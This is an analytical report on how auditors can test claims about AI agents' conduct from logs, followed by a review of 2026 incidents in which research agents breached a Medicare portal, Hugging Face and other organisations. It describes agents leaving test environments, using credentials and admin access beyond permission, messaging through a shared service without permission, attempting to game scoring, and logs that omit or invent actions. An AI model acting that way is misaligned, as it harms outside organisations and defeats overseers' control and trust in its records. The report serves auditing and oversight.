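| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment sent outside the firm must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's digest, and a signed-in person must have approved that grant before sending |
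| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | The agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | The conditions for each possible verdict |

The auditor also needs access to these records. If the firm won't release the gateway's log, the auditor can't test the claim, however carefully it is worded.

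The new claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, accepts one approval for a batch, and covers a single month. An operator could narrow a claim so far that it excludes the emails that cause trouble. Zhao's worksheet keeps the original statement on its first line so readers can see what the new wording leaves out.

To test the claim "the deployed agent is the one we documented", an auditor would compare the versions of the model, tools and approval rules in the run's records with the versions that should have been in force. An auditor can't test "our agent is safe" against the records, because the claim names no policy. Nor can an auditor fully establish that "our logs are tamper-proof", because checkpoints expose changes but don't prevent them.

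### Three verdicts

The decision rule allows three verdicts:

- **Supported:** evidence shows that the records captured every email the claim covers, and each one complied with the policy.
- **Contradicted:** the records prove that at least one of these emails broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
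- **Undecidable:** the records prove neither. The auditor then names the record that would have settled the question.

One email sent without a grant contradicts the claim that every email had one, even if half of the other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence about every email.

### One claim in five evidence states

Zhao applies the rule to five sets of evidence. The records are invented for teaching and nobody ran an agent, so the case can't show how often real agents break such policies.

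| State | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Mail gateway's log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: settings only | Not available | Not available | Not available | March claim undecidable |
| B: email tx-19 | Names a grant, the recipient and the attachment's digest | Alvarez approved that grant for the same recipient and digest | Delivery to the same recipient with the same digest | This email complied |
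| C: email tx-23 | A click under Alvarez's name, but no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivery with the same digest | March claim contradicted |
| D: email tx-31 | No grant and no identifier to connect entries | Lost for that hour | Shows no grant | This email undecidable |
| E: a fourth email | Three emails, with valid signatures and an intact hash chain | No matching grant | Four emails from the agent's account | The fourth email undecidable |

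In state A, the auditor has only the agent's settings. They show that the agent could email any domain, although its task involved one outside lawyer. That is a good reason to narrow its permissions, but the settings contain no emails, so the auditor can't use them to determine what happened in March.

The three logs are consistent for tx-19. The server recorded Alvarez's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later. The gateway computed the digest itself from the attachment it delivered, so the match doesn't depend on the agent's account. To support the March claim, the auditor would have to find the logs consistent for every other delivery too.

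Email tx-23 went to a press address with a click but no grant. Kasselman and colleagues don't count such a click as authorization by itself, but the requirement that every external email have a grant comes from the firm's own policy. The verdict therefore means that the firm broke P-7, though Alvarez may well have wanted to send the email.

The firm lost the server's log for tx-31 when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be wrong. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. This gives firms an incentive to lose incriminating logs, because a firm that loses one gets a milder verdict than a firm that keeps it. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records can't settle a claim. A buyer could settle this in the contract by requiring the vendor to prove compliance, so that an undecidable result would count against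 the vendor.

We still cannot tell whether the agent sent the extra email in state E, because people may share its account. The gateway therefore needs to record which program sent each email.

The lost hour could also affect tx-23. P-7 requires a person to approve a grant before sending, but sets no limit on how long before. If the missing hour came before tx-23, the lost log might have contained a grant that covered it, and the contradiction would no longer hold. Zhao therefore assumes that the server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued that grant. A real auditor would have to check that assumption, and the operator could make the check easier by limiting grants to a day or a week.

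### Why the agent's own log can't support the claim

Zhao's proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with valid grants, and logs them. In the second, it also sends a third email without a grant and leaves that email out of its log.

The auditor receives the same log in both histories, so any rule based on that log alone must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so "undecidable" is the only verdict that is never wrong. A more careful reader or a better model can't improve on this, because the log doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two histories apart.

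The same argument leads to three conditions for supporting a claim:

- **Coverage by an independent record.** Something outside the agent's control must rule out an unrecorded violation. The mail gateway would show the third email. But if the agent could also send mail through an ordinary webmail account, the gateway's log could look the same with or without a violation, and the problem would return.
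- **Approval bound to arguments.** If only the agent's side recorded a click, the records could be the same whether or not Alvarez approved the email. An entry on the server has the same weakness if it doesn't name the recipient.
- **Completeness as well as integrity.** The log's signatures, hash chain and checkpoints verify in both histories, so they can't reveal the third email.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A firm could meet all three and still have emails that broke the policy, in which case the records should contradict the claim. Agents might also be able to bypass the gateway, so the auditor has to test whether the firm's network blocks every other way of sending mail.

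Contradicting the claim takes less evidence. If the records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete server log contains no grant for sending it, the claim is false in every history that fits those records.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The proof rests on a simplified model of who writes the records:

1. The agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their log but never add actions that didn't happen.
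2. Independent writers, such as the gateway, are accurate and outside that team's control.
3. If an independent writer records an approval under someone's account, that person gave it.

Dropping any of these assumptions makes more histories possible, so an undecidable claim stays undecidable and the argument against relying on the agent's log still holds. But a claim that had a definite verdict may become undecidable.

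The first assumption is doubtful, because Dai and colleagues made a harness add false text to its log as easily as they made it leave text out. For tx-23, the gateway shows that somebody sent the email from the agent's account, but people may use that account too, so only the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it. If a faulty harness had logged a colleague's hand-sent email as the agent's, that email would appear to contradict the March claim, which doesn't cover it. Recording the sending program at the gateway would also remove this dependence on the agent's log.

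The second assumption is easier to accept when the suspected problem is a software fault than when it is misconduct. In Zhao's case, the firm's identity team exports the server's log and its IT department exports the gateway's, so neither log is independent of the firm.

People also interfere with records. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. The paper doesn't treat all of this as dishonesty, since some employees lacked the technical skills. Brandes (2026) reports in *Record Sufficiency* that some respondents described colleagues who falsified records. The survey wasn't about AI agents and can't show how often this happens, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a record is accurate just because another team wrote it.

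Shared accounts undermine the third assumption. If a colleague knows Alvarez's password, or the agent can use a browser in which Alvarez is signed in, either could submit an approval that Alvarez never gave, and the server would record it as valid. In that case, tx-19 may have broken the policy even though all three logs agree.

### The precedent in assurance auditing

Accountants faced the problem of vague claims long before AI agents. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 Revised*, the international auditing board's standard for checking statements other than historical financial accounts, sets conditions that an auditor must check before accepting the work. Zhao's elements correspond to several of them:

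| Assurance auditing | Claim about an agent |
|---|---|
| Suitable criteria | Policy and version |
| Subject matter | Actions and period |
| Evidence the auditor expects to obtain | Records from named writers |

Suitable criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. If the conditions aren't met and the client won't change the terms, the auditor must decline the work unless a law requires it. The same applies if the client restricts the auditor's access so much that no conclusion would be possible. An auditor of agents could refuse to test a claim about emails if the operator withheld the gateway's log, instead of accepting the job and reporting months later that the claim couldn't be decided.

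The standard also prevents a client from changing the terms without a good reason, and the auditor can't ignore evidence found before a change. These rules would stop the firm from excluding press addresses from its claim after the auditor found tx-23.

A related standard, ISA 315, distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). Matching each entry in the agent's log to one in the gateway's log tests the occurrence of the agent's entries, and matching in the other direction tests the completeness of its log.

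But Zhao's verdicts aren't professional assurance opinions. An assurance auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptable level, and can check a sample and overlook errors too small to matter. Zhao leaves out sampling, the size of errors and the auditor's independence. Sampling would be a poor way to test a claim about every email. If one email in 200 lacked a grant and the auditor checked 20 at random, the chance of finding it would be 10%. Software can check all 200 against the grants if the logs share an identifier.

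### Five dimensions and their measures

An earlier paper from the same research group describes what an agent's records must contain before anyone can judge a particular action. Nian and colleagues divide this into five dimensions and give two measures for each. As an example, suppose an agent sent four external emails. Its log contains three, and one of these entries lacks the recipient, which is one of four required fields. The other figures in the table are also invented:

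| Dimension | Share or strength | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Actions in the record ÷ actions that happened: 3 of 4, or 75% | Average share of required fields in the recorded actions: (1 + 1 + 0.75) ÷ 3, or 92% |
| In what context | Phases in the record ÷ phases that happened: 4 of 5, or 80% | Amount of missing activity: 6 steps |
| Whether it complied | Policies the record can decide ÷ all policies: 8 of 10, or 80% | Time from a violation until the record reveals it: 2 hours |
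| Who was responsible | Actions with a full chain of responsibility ÷ all actions: 2 of 4, or 50% | Average length of the chain that the record shows: 1.75 of 3 links |
| Whether the evidence is trustworthy | Protection on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (signed): 3 | Time to verify the record: 1 second |

A phase is a part of the run, such as a policy check, an approval or a retry. The phase matters because an email that looks routine may be the agent's second attempt after a rule blocked the first. The chain of responsibility runs from the tool that sent the email back through the agent to the person who requested it.

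The two measures in the first row distinguish missing entries from incomplete ones. A log could mention every email and still be useless if it never named a recipient. Nian and colleagues also prove that if no relevant entry contains a field needed to check a policy, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it holds.

An operator can't calculate all of these measures from the agent's log alone. The first divides by the number of emails actually sent, which only a second record can supply. The scale for trustworthy evidence has a related weakness. The log in state E would reach the highest level because it has signatures, even though it may be missing an email.

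Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when seven of the ten measures reach thresholds chosen for the deployment. The other three, two measures of time and the average chain length, only describe how difficult the audit would be. Nian and colleagues offer no evidence on where to set the thresholds, and the right values depend on the claim. Recording 99% of actions may be enough to study how an agent usually behaves, but if the agent sends 1,000 emails, ten go unrecorded, and any of them could contradict a claim about every email.

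The measures also work only for policies that software can check, such as "a person must approve the recipient". They can't determine whether an email disclosed information that would identify a customer. Nian and colleagues tested individual parts of their approach with their own tools and haven't completed a full audit of a deployed agent.

One of those tests concerned missing logs. An auditor used a hidden statistical signal in the agents' text to identify which agent had written each piece, with 82% to 87% accuracy. When the researchers removed all the agents' names, attribution fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. Such a signal might help show which agent wrote tx-31, but it couldn't recover a lost approval, because the email's text doesn't contain the approval.

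### What a trial would have to measure

Zhao hasn't tested the method. The proposed trial would start with complete records that contain known violations. The researchers would then remove fields, entries or the whole independent record, and re-sign the agent's shortened log so that it still verified. Auditors would judge the claims without knowing what was missing. The trial would count correct verdicts, cases correctly judged undecidable and false contradictions, and measure the time per check.

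It should also count false support separately from false contradictions. A customer who relies on a wrongly supported claim may give a dangerous agent more access, while a false contradiction is likely to prompt the operator to look for the missing evidence. The results should be compared with those of an auditor who always answers "undecidable", and so never wrongly supports or contradicts a claim but never settles one either. The method is useful only if it settles many cases with few errors.

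The test records should be damaged in different ways, since a check may catch one kind of damage and miss the rest. Brandes made 164 copies of three synthetic decision records and put one defect in each copy. A format checker rejected every copy that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the limits were blank. A record with false contents passed every automatic check that Brandes defined.

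A harder version of the trial would break the assumptions by adding invented entries, letting people use the agent's account and introducing errors into the gateway's log. Several auditors should receive the same records, because a clear decision rule ought to lead them to the same verdict. The trial would also have to include real companies. If most of them can't produce a complete log of grants for the period in question, nearly every claim will be undecidable, and companies will have to improve their logging before audits can improve.

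## What the records showed after incidents in 2026

Until somebody runs such a trial, the best evidence about real records comes from incidents. In 2026, agents that AI companies were training or testing broke into other organisations' systems several times. Three cases can be compared by asking who noticed first, how long that took, when the affected organisation heard about it, what investigators could reconstruct and who could check the result:

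| Question | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the agents act? | 18 June | 11 to 13 July | From April |
| Who first revealed it? | OpenAI, from a review of old runs | Hugging Face, from its own records | Anthropic |
| How long did detection take? | Nearly eight weeks | At most five days for Hugging Face, eight or nine for OpenAI | Up to about four months |
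| When did the affected party hear from the company? | Four weeks after detection | Within about a day of OpenAI's alert | Public disclosure on 30 July |
| What could investigators reconstruct? | What the agent read, and a test file it created | More than 17,000 events, and later the models behind them | The models involved and the number of organisations |
| Who could check? | Services Australia, from its server logs | Hugging Face and, for one week of events, two research organisations | The three organisations, if they kept logs |

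### The Medicare portal

The government agency Services Australia runs a portal with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes how an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the portal on 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Canberra) and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

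Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November show what happened next:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident after a review of billions of past runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address where Services Australia collects security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, staff found it in a daily check of the inbox.
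- On 15 September, the agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline.
- On 19 September, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident.

The email came twelve weeks after the break-in, and OpenAI had known about the break-in for the last four of those weeks. The exposure-time calculation for the invoice agent allowed five minutes for a decision, but the decision to tell the agency took those four weeks. Anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it until the portal went offline.

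OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had delayed contacting anyone because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He conceded that it should have made contact much sooner, and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

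Services Australia had its own server logs, a record independent of OpenAI's, but it began comparing them with OpenAI's account only after the email. At PocketOS, people noticed the deletion at once because it broke the service. If an agent copies some files and leaves a website working, somebody has to monitor the logs to find out.

OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated much of this on 18 September, while the agency was still checking its logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. The finding may well be right, but at that point it relied partly on information from the company that had caused the incident.

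The reported number of websites also changed. When the government announced the breach in September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese mentioned three other websites that the agent might have contacted. His deputy said those contacts appeared to be normal use of public information (reported in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, including some non-public data, on at least five federal and state government websites.

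The public can check only part of the government's response. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the tabled documents run to almost 100 pages, but that the government released only the recommendations of its "rapid review" and withheld the findings. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

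### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't identify the model behind them. Like the bank's entry for an invoice payment, the company's records didn't show the reason for the actions.

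OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says its agents were taking cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off when they left the test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation, on 19 July, was about agents acting against OpenAI's own infrastructure, not about the Hugging Face compromise.

The two companies then compared their records by hand. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. These matches convinced OpenAI that both companies were probably investigating the same incident, and it announced its part the next day.

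OpenAI had received several warnings before the intrusion:

| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents exchanging messages through a shared software service and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team observed it, but testing and training went on |
| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
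| 5 July | Agents with administrator access to the shared service, which had gone down the night before | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving new runs a shared credential |

Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and four days later agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

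The monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, but the people who received it decided to let the test run. An operator that measures only detection speed would have counted that day as a success.

The cleanup also suggests how much a revocation has to cover when many agents have been active. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models, but six days later they found one more version still in use.

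### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, to analyse the agents' behaviour. They published 91 pages on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their task to events between 7 and 13 July.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Nobody could have derived these figures from OpenAI's summary alone, so the reviewers must have had detailed records of the agents' activity. Only OpenAI could say whether those records were complete for the events on its side.

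The review also produced a different explanation of why the agents attacked. OpenAI writes that they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their test online. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, with stealing the answers a lesser aim. Outsiders with only OpenAI's report would not have known that the evidence allowed another explanation.

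The chosen week leaves out the decisions that matter most for judging OpenAI's controls. It starts after the warnings of May, June and early July and ends before the alert of 19 July. METR and Redwood could therefore describe what the agents did during the attack, but they weren't assigned to check why staff had let the June test continue or how quickly the company responded. The public depends on OpenAI's account for those answers. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it wasn't acting as an independent auditor, because OpenAI had retained it to assist its outside lawyers.

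### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic publicly disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), code that one of the models had published ran on 15 systems.

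Anthropic also searched for cases like the one in Australia. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the October hearing that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" without finding a breach of an Australian government website (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). That is useful evidence if the transcripts cover all the relevant runs and the search method can detect such a breach. The Australian agencies could test the claim by searching their own server logs for traffic from Anthropic's systems.

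The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an incident in one of its tests was contained much faster, within an hour. Quick containment limits the damage, but an outsider can't tell from the time alone how much an agent did before anyone noticed.

### Changes in place and changes promised

OpenAI has published the most about what it changed. Its August report puts many measures under the heading "Changes made", although the text below says that the company is still developing some of them. Separated by their actual status, and with what Kwon told the committee in October, they look like this:

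| Area | Reported as in place | Promised or still in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and access | New research runs no longer receive the shared credential; the service that the agents misused is gone from that environment | Narrower network access across all research systems |
| Approval | Staff can end an experiment after a severe alert, and are expected to pause it if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Clear rules on who may pause, isolate and restart systems |
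| Monitoring | Automated review of the models' reasoning and tool calls in training and testing of the most advanced models | The same for every model connected to tools; automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert |
| Notification | Affected organisations hear immediately, even if the facts are incomplete | Support for a legal duty to report |
| Outside access to records | One review, limited to a week of events | Outside evaluators working inside the company |

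The 30-minute rule is the most direct response to what happened on 27 June. It reverses the default, so doubt about an alert now leads to a pause. The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying, so an agent could still run for up to an hour before a pause.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company calculated this itself, already knowing what to look for. An alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and staff didn't act on one in June.

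There is some evidence of faster notification. KBC reports that Kwon told the committee real-time monitoring had allowed OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, much sooner than the earlier twelve weeks. But if the monitoring caught this hack as it happened, an agent had again reached a system it shouldn't have, so the new controls were better at detecting such access than at preventing it.

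OpenAI also tested how much its product safeguards would have helped. In the same cybersecurity test, models were over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. OpenAI later ran its automated reviewer on records from the incident, and the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. Both results come from OpenAI and concern a test it already knew well, but they suggest that an agent in a commercial product poses less risk than the research models in these incidents.

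Outside access has changed least. OpenAI's August plan has four parts: security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. An internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the work. In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The value of this access will depend on which records the evaluators may read. Evaluators who could choose the period they review could examine the June decision that METR and Redwood's assignment left out.

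### Incidents without a public timeline

OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents, according to Information Age. Its review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The cases with a detailed public timeline are therefore a small and probably unusual selection. Hugging Face went public before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved, and the Medicare documents came out because a senator asked for them.

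An average of the detection times would mean little, because it would leave out incidents that nobody has detected, including the ones that stay hidden longest. The cases also don't give a rate of incidents per run, since nobody outside the companies knows how many runs there were or how many incidents went unnoticed in the reviews.

The Medicare breach shows that an operator can hold the evidence of an incident for weeks without noticing it, and that the affected party may not notice either. It doesn't show how common this is among companies whose agents pay invoices. The agents in these cases were mostly research models with reduced safeguards, and the companies running them had far more staff and computing power for an investigation than an ordinary business has.

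The companies also choose what to report and when. OpenAI discussed another incident, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki, only after Reuters reported on it. The company said in a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

A legal duty to report would make the public record depend less on these choices. According to Fortune (2026), the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days in the most severe cases. These reports go to a regulator, so the affected organisation might still hear nothing, and the public may not know whether a company met its deadline. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki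 but wouldn't say when. In September, no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review, but the relevant one is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no new duty.

The parliamentary committee went further in its final report. Its 46 recommendations, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), include clear deadlines for reporting incidents and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems. The committee also wants to stop regulators from basing penalties on information that companies must hand over about possible unauthorised activity, which would give companies less reason to hide an incident. Regulators could still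 investigate independently. A deadline that starts when a company detects a breach could have removed most of the four-week wait in the Medicare case, but not the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed.
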